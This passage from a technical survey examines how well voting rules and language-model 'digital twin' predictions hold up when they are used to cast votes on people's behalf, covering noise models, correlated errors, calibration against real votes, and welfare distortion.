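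Caching (storing results for reuse) saves the most computation when the options stay the same. A consultation's proposals do not change, so the system can make each prediction once and keep it. The food charity's distances and waiting times change with every donation, so few complete predictions could be reused. But the description of the voter stays the same. If it comes first in the prompt, the system can store the model's intermediate results for that part and process only the new text. When the voter's past answers make up 450 of the prompt's 500 tokens, this avoids reprocessing about 90% of the prompt.

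A more drastic form of caching uses the language model only to represent the options. Lequeu and colleagues tested a method that turns each proposal into an embedding once, then learns a list of numbers for each participant from their votes. A prediction again takes only a sum of products. The large consultation then needs 4,366 model calls instead of 250 million. If each list has 50 numbers, the 238 million predictions take about 12 billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds. The method was almost as accurate as the best one in the study.

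Sampling also works for language models if the designer needs only the overall level of support. A sample of about 2,700 voters is enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate the predicted support for all 4,366 proposals to within five percentage points, with at most a 1% chance that any estimate is further off. That takes about 12 million calls, a twentieth of the full number. But sampling does not fill in each person's missing votes, so it cannot show which groups of people agree.

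The designer can also cluster voters with similar past answers and make one prediction per group. With 100 groups, the large consultation would need 436,600 calls. If the model predicts a single yes or no for each group, the whole group is counted as voting the same way, and the minority's votes are lost. Predicting the share of the group that would agree preserves those votes, if the model estimates the share well.

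The mixture of a few summary models that Noothigattu and colleagues suggested works the same way. For the Borda count, the formula for expected points already combines such models quickly. The system calculates each model's pairwise probabilities, weights them by the share of voters the model represents, and adds them up. With 20 linear models, ten options and 23 features, predicting each model's values for the options takes 4,600 multiplications in total. Copeland's rule can use the same weighted sums.

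Finding groups that preserve the important disagreements is harder, and the right number of groups depends on the population. A designer can test a proposed grouping by predicting each person's preferences individually in a random sample of cases and counting how often the winner changes. If the winner stays the same in all 300 sampled cases, for example, the designer can be 95% confident that the grouping changes fewer than about 1% of decisions.

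## Independent prediction errors and the choice of voting rule

Even a system that consults every model and counts the votes exactly is counting predictions, some of which are wrong. The food charity's models, for example, got roughly one comparison in ten wrong. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on the predicted preferences as on the true ones. Under their model of the errors, the Borda count is likely to do so when the options' scores are far enough apart, but pairwise-majority consistent rules can fail even when the majorities are large.

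### The Mallows model

The errors follow a model that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. It starts from a true ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. If a ranking orders d pairs of options differently from the true one, its probability is

φ^d / Z,

where φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each further disagreement multiplies the probability by φ. When φ is close to 0 the predictions are nearly perfect, and when it is 1 every ranking is equally likely.

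With three options, two rankings differ from the true ranking on one pair of options, two differ on two pairs, and one differs on all three. If φ = 0.5, then Z = 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 2.625. The prediction matches the true ranking exactly with probability 1/2.625, or 38%, and reverses it completely with probability 0.125/2.625, or 5%.

The model confuses neighbours in the true ranking more often than options that are far apart. It puts two neighbours in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ). For a voter's first and k-th choices, Kahng and colleagues derive the probability

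k/(1 − φ^k) − (k − 1)/(1 − φ^(k−1)).

With φ = 0.5, this is 67% for the first and second choices and 76% for the first and third.

Researchers usually use the Mallows model when there is one correct ranking that everyone perceives imperfectly. Kahng and colleagues instead assume each voter has their own true ranking, and use the noise to represent the learning algorithm's mistakes. They consider the model a good fit because the algorithm learns from pairwise comparisons and the model measures error by counting the pairs in the wrong order.

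To find φ from the measured accuracy of 90%, we need to know how far apart the compared options were in the voter's ranking. If they were neighbours, φ would be 1/9. The models would then rank a voter's thirtieth choice above the first less than once in 10²⁶ predictions, which is hard to believe. Kahng and colleagues therefore add a parameter κ and treat the 90% as the accuracy when comparing a voter's first and κ-th choices. Their formula gives φ ≈ 0.71 if κ is 10, and φ ≈ 0.90 if κ is 30. Nobody knows the right κ for the food charity, so Kahng and colleagues state their main theorem for every κ.

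### The guarantee for the Borda count

Suppose that option a's average Borda score per voter is at least 2s points higher than b's. The theorem holds for any accuracy above 50% and any ε > 0. It guarantees a constant T such that, if s is at least T·κ·log κ, the noise reverses a and b with probability at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. The chance of a reversal therefore falls exponentially as the electorate grows. The proof has four steps:

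1. In one voter's predicted ranking, the chance that an option falls s or more places is at most φ^s/(1 − φ). The same limit applies to rising s places.
2. For an option's average score to fall by s, its falls in the n rankings must add up to at least ns places. Because the errors are independent, any particular way of dividing those places among the voters has probability at most φ^(ns)/(1 − φ)ⁿ.
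3. The number of ways to divide them is at most (C·s)ⁿ for some constant C. The total probability is therefore at most (C·s·φ^s/(1 − φ))ⁿ.
4. A reversal requires a's average to fall by s or b's to rise by s, which at most doubles this probability. Since φ^s shrinks faster than s grows, a large enough gap makes the quantity in brackets less than 1, and its n-th power then shrinks exponentially.

This argument works only when the gap is very large. The bound in the proof becomes useful at a gap of about 13 points when φ = 0.5 and about 160 points when φ = 0.9. The largest possible gap is 2 points with three options and 237 with the food charity's 238 organisations. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for short lists, although the Borda count may still do well on them. Kahng and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for other rules that give strictly fewer points for each lower place.

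### How noise reverses a majority

The second theorem covers all pairwise-majority consistent rules, including Kemeny's, Copeland's, Schulze's and Ranked Pairs. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any three or more options, there are profiles in which the pairwise majorities form a ranking and each majority's margin is a fixed share of the electorate, yet if the electorate is large enough, the majorities among the predicted preferences almost certainly form a different ranking. These rules all return the ranking that the majorities form, so their results change too.

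For example, suppose 60% of voters rank x, y, z and 40% rank y, z, x, with φ = 0.5. The first group ranks y just below x, so a third of the predictions for that group put y above x. The second group ranks x two places below y, so only 24% of the predictions for that group put x above y. Overall, a prediction puts x above y with probability 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.238 = 0.495.

| Comparison | True support | Expected support in the predictions |
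|---|---|---|
| x over y | 60% | 49.5% |
| x over z | 60% | 59.0% |
| y over z | 100% | 66.7% |

The true majorities form the ranking x, y, z, but the predicted ones form y, x, z. The noise makes x lose more support than y does because x's supporters see less distance between x and y, even though no model is biased towards y.

The Borda count picks y both times. The true averages are 1.2 points for x, 1.4 for y and 0.4 for z, and the noise changes them to 1.09, 1.17 and 0.74. But the lead shrinks, so the result is only safe in a fairly large electorate. The reversal of the majority needs an even larger one:

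| Voters | Chance that a predicted majority prefers y to x | Chance that the predicted Borda count puts y above x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 voters, the majority contest is close to a coin toss, and the Borda count fails to reproduce its own result about a quarter of the time.

In this example, the reversal happens for any true majority for x between 50% and 61%, so it does not depend on a finely tuned profile. In a long list, if the opponents of x rank it last, noise hardly ever moves x above their favourite, and a majority of up to (1 + φ)/2 can be reversed. That is 75% when φ = 0.5 and 95% when φ = 0.9. Larger majorities are preserved in a big electorate, because each supporter's prediction keeps the right order with probability at least 1/(1 + φ), so more than half of all predictions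 still favour x. Majority rules therefore have a guarantee too, but it may require very large majorities.

Noise can also reverse a narrow lead under the Borda count. With three options, it multiplies every gap between expected Borda scores by the same factor, 3/7 in the example, so a large enough electorate keeps the order. With four options, the factor is only approximately the same for every gap. If 667 voters in 1,000 rank a, b, c, d and the other 333 rank c, b, d, a, then a averages 2.001 points and b averages 2.000. Noise with φ = 0.5 changes their expected scores to 1.756 and 1.762, which puts b ahead.

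Robustness also does not guarantee correctness, since a rule that always chose y, whatever the votes, would be perfectly robust. In the three-option example, x is the first choice of 60% of the voters and beats both other options, but the Borda count picks y on the true preferences and, in a large electorate, almost always on the predictions too. Anyone who thinks the majority's favourite should win will consider the Borda count reliably wrong here. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, prove that a small amount of independent noise does not remove failures of this kind, because they occur across whole regions of similar profiles. In this example, the Borda count ranks y above x as long as the true majority for x is below two-thirds. The Borda winner can also depend on which losing options are on the list, even when the predictions are accurate.

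### Votes as estimates of one correct ranking

Older research reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same rules. Condorcet suggested in 1785 that voters are imperfect judges of a single true ranking, each more likely than not to order any pair correctly. In modern terms, every vote comes from a Mallows model centered on that ranking. The probability of all the votes is then φ raised to the total number of pairwise disagreements with the ranking, divided by a constant. The ranking that makes the votes most probable is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the ranking Kemeny's rule selects. Peyton Young made this argument in 1988.

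Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) proved in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that no rule needs fewer votes than Kemeny's to recover the true ranking. They also proved that, for every pairwise-majority consistent rule, the number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options. When φ = 0.5, voters order each pair correctly at least two-thirds of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 votes are then enough to recover the true ranking of ten options with 99% probability, and about 270 are enough for 238 options.

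The number of votes plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of options, because the worst options are almost never ranked first and first-place votes cannot distinguish them. Caragiannis and his co-authors proved that for the Borda count, a number of votes growing slightly faster than the square of the number of options is enough, though fewer may also be enough.

Majority rules do well in this setting because all the voters lean towards the same order on every pair, so a large majority is almost certainly right. When voters truly disagree, two groups can lean towards opposite orders, and noise can reduce their support by different amounts, as in the example. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, call the first problem collective estimation and the second collective compromise. The food charity's problem is mostly compromise, because a volunteer who cares about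 distance and a client who cares about need are not making different guesses about the same fact.

The best rule for estimation also depends on the noise. According to Pitis and Zhang, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that every rule that gives points for places, including the Borda count, finds the most likely truth under some kind of independent noise, while Copeland's rule does so under none. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah call Condorcet's noise model "quite unrealistic" and look for a rule that finds the truth under any reasonable noise, given enough votes. The only such rule within a very broad family is to choose the ranking that appears most often among the votes.

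In the three-option example, that rule would keep x first. The ranking x, y, z makes up 26.7% of the expected predictions, ahead of y, z, x with 21.0%, so the majority's preference can still be recovered despite the noise. But with 238 organisations, almost no two predicted rankings would be identical, so the rule would be useless.

### What the simulations show

Kahng and colleagues tested the Borda count on 100 voters and 40 options, a more realistic size than the theorem requires. They drew each voter's true ranking from a Mallows model with parameter φ, centered on a fixed ranking or, with a set probability, on its reverse. They then added noise with the same φ and recorded how often the noise reversed each pair of options in the Borda ranking. They used nine values of φ from 0.1 to 0.9 and drew, on average, 0%, 30% or 50% of the voters from the model centered on the reversed ranking.

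When all the voters came from one ranking, there were no reversals for φ up to 0.3. When pairs were grouped by the gap between their true average Borda scores, the error rate in the worst group was under 1% for φ = 0.4, about 10% for φ = 0.5 and close to 50% for φ = 0.9. The error rate fell quickly as the gap grew, even at noise levels where the theorem would require a gap larger than is possible with 40 options.

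Near-ties remained unpredictable. With two equally likely camps, the worst error rate for φ = 0.4 rose from under 1% to about 40%. Kahng and colleagues conclude that the chance of an error depends on the gap and not on how they generated the profile. Both findings can hold because each of their groups covers a range of gaps one point wide, and a divided electorate probably produces many more pairs separated by a small fraction of a point. A system could therefore report the gap with its choice, so that staff know when the predictions barely separate two organisations.

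The values of φ in these simulations are not directly comparable to the value in the three-option example. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) warn in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* that a fixed φ produces relatively less noise as the list gets longer. With φ = 0.5, the model reverses 30% of pairs on average for three options, but only 5% for 40. Reversing about 29% of pairs among 40 options requires a φ of 0.9, so the example is about as noisy as the noisiest simulations.

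### Typical profiles and other kinds of noise

Kahng and colleagues simulated only the Borda count, so their experiments do not compare it with majority rules. Their negative theorem concerns specially chosen profiles and does not show how common these are. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues compare Borda with majority rules in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022). They generated elections with 100 voters and ten options, applied Mallows noise to every vote, and measured how much noise was needed to push the original winner's chance of winning below 50%.

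Copeland's rule and the Borda count were the most robust to noise, and plurality was the least. Even when the original votes were completely random, the winners under Copeland's rule and the Borda count had, on average, at least an even chance of still winning until the noise reversed about 20% of the pairs in each voter's ranking. For plurality and instant-runoff voting, the limit was about 10%. On typical profiles, then, a pairwise-majority consistent rule such as Copeland's can be as robust as the Borda count.

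The comparison changed when the researchers reversed some of the votes to create two opposed camps. If slightly more than half of the voters rank the options from first to tenth and the rest rank them in reverse, the first option wins under Copeland's rule, but the second is so close behind that a single swap in a few votes can change the winner. Under instant-runoff voting, the final contest is usually between the first and tenth options, and noise seldom reverses their order in a vote. Boehmer and his co-authors consider Copeland's fragility here reasonable because the election is close.

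*Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) studied a different kind of noise, which replaces some votes with random rankings. The original votes were also random, with every ranking equally likely. The table shows how often the winner changed with three options.

| Rule | 1% of votes replaced | 10% of votes replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% |
| Borda count | 6.6% | 21.4% |
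| Kemeny's rule | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| Ranked Pairs | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Copeland's rule | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Kemeny's rule is almost as stable as the Borda count here, although it belongs to the family that the negative theorem covers. Plurality, the least robust rule under Mallows noise, is among the most stable. Heilman conjectures that the Borda count is the most stable of all rules that treat options equally, give each voter little influence, and never elect an option that loses every pairwise contest. Without the limit on influence, a dictatorship can be more stable. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (Heilman, 2023) proves the conjecture for three options, but only when the noise replaces about nine votes in ten, and predictions that poor would be useless to a virtual democracy.

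How robust a voting rule appears depends as much on the definition of robustness as on the noise. *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) considers a single random swap of two neighbouring options in one vote, and judges each rule by its worst profile, the set of votes where the swap is most likely to change the winner. With ten options, plurality keeps its winner at least 89% of the time, but the Borda count may do so only 10% of the time. In the Borda count's worst profile, all the options are tied, so almost any swap produces a new winner. Kahng and colleagues exclude such profiles by requiring a gap between the options.

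SalehiAbari and Larson (2021), in *Group recommendation with noisy subjective preferences*, compared four common rules in a setting closer to virtual democracy, where each person has their own preferences but votes according to a noisy estimate of them. No rule was reliable in every case, and changing the distribution of the noise could turn the most reliable rule into the least reliable. Designers therefore have good reason to measure their actual models' errors before choosing a rule, instead of assuming that the errors follow the Mallows model.

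### Voters whose models differ in accuracy

Kahng and colleagues give every voter the same φ, but the kidney experiments by Keswani and colleagues showed that some people are much harder to predict than others. Such differences can reverse the result of even a Borda count, however many voters there are.

Suppose that in the three-option example φ is 0.2 for x's supporters and 0.5 for y's supporters. The models then order neighbouring options correctly 83% of the time for x's supporters and 67% for y's. The noise shrinks the Borda gaps to 77% of their true size for x's supporters and 43% for y's. Under the true rankings y leads x by 0.2 points per voter, but under the predicted rankings x leads by 0.12 and wins. People with poorly fitted models lose influence because their predicted rankings are closer to random.

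If the goal were estimation, this loss of influence would be welcome. Pitis and Zhang studied voters whose errors are independent but unequal, and found that giving more weight to better-informed voters improves the estimate. They also note that unequal weights may be unfair in settings such as national elections. If the goal is a compromise between people who really disagree, the lost influence would have to be restored. In the example, dividing each camp's gaps by its shrinkage would restore y's lead on average. But this would also amplify the random errors of the worst models, and it requires a good estimate of each voter's φ.

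A model can report how uncertain it is instead of giving a single ranking. Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, studied people who are unsure of their own preferences and express them as probabilities over rankings. They showed, in theory and on real data, that ignoring this uncertainty can lead to a worse collective ranking. An efficient algorithm can find a collective ranking close to the best.

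All the large-electorate guarantees described here also assume that the errors in different voters' models are independent. The proof for the Borda count uses this assumption to multiply the probabilities of separate errors, which is why the risk falls so quickly as the number of voters grows. If many models share a mistake, for instance because they all lack the same feature, adding voters does not remove it.

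## Prediction errors that many models share

Suppose 55% of voters support a proposal, and a system predicts each voter's answer with 90% accuracy. If its errors are independent and equally likely for supporters and opponents, predicted support is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 54%, and the proposal still passes. If the system instead errs only by mistaking supporters for opponents, its accuracy is still 90%, but predicted support is 55 − 10 = 45%, and the proposal fails.

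Accuracy depends on how many voters the system mispredicts, but the error in the predicted vote share depends on how many more errors go one way than the other. If the system mispredicts 10% of voters, true support of 55% can appear as anything from 45% to 65%. At that error rate, only predicted support above 60% or below 40% shows for certain which side has the majority.

More voters help only when the prediction errors aren't biased toward one side. Independent and symmetric errors leave the majority unchanged about 91% of the time with 100 voters and over 99.9% of the time with 1,000. If the models mispredict only supporters, the system gets the right result about 4% of the time with 100 voters and almost never with 1,000.

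A shared error can also change from question to question, overstating support for one proposal and understating it for the next. Let σ² be the variance of each model's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two voters' models. The average error of N models then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The second term vanishes as N grows, but the first remains. If ρ is only 0.1, a million models do no better than ten models with independent errors.

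### Where shared errors come from

If the food charity's list of features omits refrigeration, all the models will predict support for sending milk to organisations that cannot store it, even if most voters would object.

Sparse data also causes shared errors. With little data on each person, a hierarchical model pulls its predictions towards the group's average, which can distort the total even when the average is right. If 55% of voters support a proposal and the system has no data that distinguishes them, its best prediction for each voter is support, so it predicts 100% support overall. It predicts the winning side correctly but leaves out the minority. If the average comes from the wrong population, the models can all be wrong in the same way.

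When language models predict people's preferences, the same base model usually makes the predictions for everyone. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested digital twins, which are simulations of particular people that a language model produces from information about them. The researchers compared answers generated by Claude Opus 4.6 with three real surveys of American adults. Across nearly 300 questions, the estimates were off by an average of 12 percentage points. For example, the estimate for approval of President Trump was 46%, when the actual figure was 34%. The researchers also repeated some questions with GPT-5.1, keeping everything else the same. GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it was, while Opus made it look more moderate, so at least some of the error came from the base model.

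Language models also rely on stereotypes. In Pew's experiment, 95% of the simulated Republicans and Republican-leaning independents had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of the real ones. If this group made up 45% of the voters, that error alone would add about 17 points to total support.

Base models tend to make similar errors, which limits the benefit of mixing them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, averaging three such models reduces the variance of the error by 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer.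 Both studies used questions with a correct answer. Errors in predicting people's preferences may be less correlated, as the opposite errors in Pew's comparison suggest.

### What individual accuracy misses

In their study of predicted votes, Lequeu and colleagues used seven consultations from Polis and three from Remesh as well as the four they collected themselves, making 14 in all. The topics included Uber's regulation in Taiwan, the minimum wage in Seattle and taxation in Germany. They trained each method on 70% of the votes, tuned it on 15% and tested it on the rest. The methods belonged to five families:

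- Collaborative filtering predicts a vote from people with similar voting records, or from proposals that received similar votes.
- Nearest-neighbour methods copy the person's own vote on the proposal with the most similar text.
- Factorisation machines learn a list of numbers for each person and each proposal. A variant called STUMP also uses the proposals' texts.
- A graph neural network treats votes as positive or negative links between people and proposals.
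- A language model, Qwen3-8B, predicts a vote from a prompt containing the person's other votes.

The researchers measured individual accuracy as the average of accuracy on "agree" votes and accuracy on "disagree" votes, so that a method could not score well by always predicting the more common answer. They then compared it with three measures of the group as a whole.

The approval-rate hit ratio is the share of proposals whose approval rate remains plausible after the system fills in the missing votes. For example, if 60 of 100 real votes favour a proposal, the 95% confidence interval for its true approval rate runs from about 50% to 69%. The proposal counts as a hit if its approval rate in the completed data falls within that range.

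Consensus distortion measures errors in the predicted approval rates of groups, such as those defined by age or politics. For each proposal, it takes the largest gap between any group's predicted and real approval rates, then averages these gaps over the proposals. An ordinary fairness test can miss such errors. Suppose one group supports a first proposal and opposes a second, while another group does the opposite. A system that predicts 50% support for both groups on both proposals is equally inaccurate for each group, so it passes the fairness test even though it predicts no disagreement between them.

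Community stability measures how well clusters of people who vote alike are preserved after the missing votes are filled in. A score of 100 means the clusters are identical, and 0 means they overlap no more than they would by chance.

Individual accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in the hit ratio (an R² of 0.05), 13% in consensus distortion between political groups and 14% in community stability. The graph neural network was the most accurate method overall, but ranked fifth on the hit ratio and on community stability, and sixth on consensus distortion. Lequeu and colleagues consider the STUMP methods the best compromise because they were slightly less accurate but distorted the collective results much less.

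No method had a hit ratio above 0.95 on any dataset. The lowest average consensus distortion was 21.7 points, and the highest average community stability was only 22.9. As the number of known votes per person increased from one to 16 or more, accuracy and consensus distortion improved, but the hit ratio and community stability hardly changed. The researchers conclude that some of the failures are structural and not a result of missing data.

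These results are strong evidence against relying on accuracy alone, but the individual figures need careful interpretation. Even perfect predictions would have a hit ratio of only about 0.95, so a ratio of 0.95 or lower does not show how large the errors were. The measure also assumes that the people who voted on a proposal resemble those who didn't. Independent errors can cause misses too. If predictions are 75% accurate and errors are symmetric, a proposal with 80% approval has a predicted approval of 65%.

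The 21.7-point distortion figure comes from the three consultations with data on participants' backgrounds. Two of these averaged only about six votes per proposal before the researchers set some votes aside for testing. With so few votes in each group, chance alone can produce large gaps, so some of the distortion is probably noise.

### Language-model copies of individual people

A system with detailed data about each person might avoid these problems. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other traits. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 to create a digital twin, then ran 19 new preregistered studies on both the people and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article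 and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. Gupta (2026) reported the results for *Science News* in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

In the table below, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the twins reproduced differences between people on the same outcome.

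| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation but added almost nothing to the accuracy of a demographic profile. On average, the twins' mean answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would be roughly as accurate as the twins, although their studies averaged about 710 participants each. Hundreds of twins did no better than this because many of them shared the same errors.

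The twins' answers had five systematic distortions. They varied too little, with a smaller spread than the people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They followed demographic stereotypes, and were closer to the answers of twins based only on demographics than to those of the real people. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were too favourable to other people and to technology, so a predicted vote on hiring by algorithm would probably overstate support for it. They also showed more knowledge and rationality than the real people did.

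Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem, and the best correlation in any set-up was 0.232. The personal data may partly explain this, since even a conventional machine-learning model trained on 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict had a correlation below 0.29. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar lack of individuality in personality questionnaires, where many predictions had a low average error because they stayed close to the population's average.

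The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also surveyed them. The task was to predict each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, excluding questions that overlapped with the interview.

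Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time. Using demographic profiles raised accuracy only to 60.4%, while using interviews and surveys together raised it to 72.8%. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the simulations using interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the target questions was more accurate than the simulations, at 75.2%.

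Compared with demographic profiles, the combined data also reduced the shared distortions, removing 50% of the bias in average answers, 57% of the missing variation and 60% of the exaggerated link between attitudes and ideology. Half of the bias in the averages remains, and this is the distortion that can change the result of a vote.

Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues probably got different results mainly because they asked about different things. The General Social Survey covers settled attitudes to topics such as religion, family and politics, which people also discuss in a long interview. Many of Peng's outcomes were reactions to unfamiliar situations. Consistent with this, Park's simulations of economic games were no better with interviews and surveys than with demographics. A virtual democracy used repeatedly for the same kind of decision is closer to the favourable case of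 the General Social Survey, especially if its models can be trained on other voters' answers.

Predictions can also improve a collective ranking when only a few people have voted. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used 8,719 choices by 267 Brazilians between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential campaign to estimate the whole group's support for 67 policies, measured by how often each won its comparisons. Estimates from a random 5% of the participants, or about 13 people, had an R² of roughly 30% against the full group's results. Adding a language model's predictions for a fifth of the other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 points.

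This is a large gain, but over a very small sample. R² is also unaffected by errors that shift every policy's support by the same amount, though such errors don't change the ranking. All six language models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than non-graduates.

Results improve further when the system already knows the real national total. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on published survey results to predict how the answers of groups such as young women or people in one region differ from their country's overall answer. On 278 new questions, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match a group's real results, compared with 5.6% if every group were given the national figure. Claude Opus 5.5, without this training, had an error of 3.3% in a separate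 test on new questions. Imam's company sells a product based on the trained model, but the comparison also favoured a competitor's model. Most of the accuracy comes from knowing the national total, which suggests combining predictions with some real votes.

### Calibrating predictions against real votes

A system can measure a shared error by asking a random sample of voters for their real answers and comparing these with its predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach statistical calibration. In its simplest form,

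corrected support = average prediction for all voters + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in the sample.

In the opening example, the system predicts 45% support when the truth is 55%. If it asks 400 random voters, about 40 will be supporters it had counted as opponents, so it adds about 10 points and gets 55%. The standard error of this estimate is 1.5 points. An ordinary poll of 400 people would have a standard error of 2.5 points, and it would take a poll of about 1,100 people to match the calibrated estimate.

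The savings are this large only because the predictions are 90% accurate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real answers to correct language models' predictions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Depending on how the models generated the answers, the average error fell from 35–86% of the true value to about 3–5%. Most of this improvement came from the real answers. Adding the predictions helped only as much as surveying at most 14% more people, and often only 1% or 2% more.

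These figures come from a version of the method that gives less weight to unhelpful predictions. Giving the predictions full weight made the estimates less precise than those based on the 100 real answers alone. The researchers also found that a designer with few real answers should use most of them to correct the total rather than to train the model.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* why the savings are often small. Calibration can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers. This limit is 67% in the 90% example, where the correlation is 0.82, and 4% at the average correlation of 0.197 in Peng's studies.

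Across 12 behavioural experiments with digital twins built from the same 500-question dataset, Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.028 between the twins' responses and those of the people they modelled. A correlation this low limits the saving in real votes to less than 0.1%. In one experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect of rewording a question fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people), but the correlation between individual responses was only 0.003. Calibration can therefore remove a shared error even when the predictions are poor, but it reduces the number of real votes needed only if the predictions distinguish one voter from another.

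The method extends to voting rules that use pairwise comparisons. The share of voters who prefer one option to another is an average, so a system can correct it in the same way and then apply the Borda count or Copeland's rule to the corrected shares. To report a group's support accurately, the system would need a separate sample from that group, because correcting the total can leave errors within groups.

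The food charity cannot collect new answers for every donation, but it could ask its voters each month about a random selection of past donations and apply the correction to later ones. This works only if the errors stay the same. Wang and colleagues warn that a correction learned from one population may not suit another, and Pew's results show a similar problem between questions. The twins somewhat overstated concern about the cost of healthcare and consumer goods but greatly understated concern about electricity prices, so a correction based on the first two would have made the estimate for electricity worse. Food donations are more alike than news topics, so the charity has a better chance of finding a stable correction.

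### Reporting uncertainty and asking people directly

A system should base its stated uncertainty on how far its past predicted totals were from the real ones. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, Pew's average error of 12 points implies a standard deviation of about 15. Predicted support of 60% then leaves roughly a 25% chance that most people are opposed. A formula that assumed independent errors would give a margin of error of less than one point for 10,000 voters, and the result would appear certain.

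Imam used past errors to decide when to trust a model. An automatic check, tuned on half of a survey's questions, either accepted the model's adjustment for a group or used the published national figure instead. In a test with an earlier model, the check accepted 74% of the adjustments on opinion surveys and kept their full benefit. It accepted only 2% on a transport survey, where the adjustments made the estimates worse.

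When the predicted margin is small, the system can ask the voters. The food charity has few enough voters to ask all of them, if the food will keep long enough. For a larger electorate, a random sample of about 400 people gives a margin of error of five points, and a sample of about 9,600 gives a margin of one point.

The designer must set the threshold for a "small" margin based on the size of the shared error. A system that asks only when predicted support is within three points of 50% would not ask in the opening example, where it predicts 45% and the truth is 55%. Even a wide threshold misses errors that produce a large false majority. Pew's twins indicated that 86% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents considered billionaires bad for the country, when only 45% did. To catch such errors, the system must also ask about some decisions chosen at random, whatever the predicted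 margin.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes dividing a limited number of real answers among the questions according to how hard the model's predictions are to correct. The designer estimates this difficulty from earlier questions that both people and the model answered. A poor estimate wastes some of the answers but does not bias the totals, because the correction uses only the new answers.

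## Strength of preference and lost welfare

Even a perfectly predicted ranking leaves out how much the voter cares. Suppose 51% of voters are almost indifferent between x and y but lean towards x, and the other 49% care only about y. Majority rule picks x. If each voter has one unit of utility to divide between the two options, the 51% put about half a unit on each, and the 49% put everything on y. The average utility, or welfare, is about 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255 for x and 0.255 + 0.49 = 0.745 for y, so y has about 2.9 times the welfare of x.

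No voting rule can detect this from the rankings. If the 51% cared only about x and the 49% were almost indifferent, everyone would submit the same ranking as before, but x would produce about three times as much welfare as y.

### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss, called distortion, in 2006. A voting rule's distortion is the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the option the rule selects, in the worst case over all utilities the voters might have. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the results, most of which assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and sum to one. Without such a limit, a single voter with an enormous utility could outweigh everyone else, and no deterministic rule (one that makes no random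 choices) would have a finite distortion.

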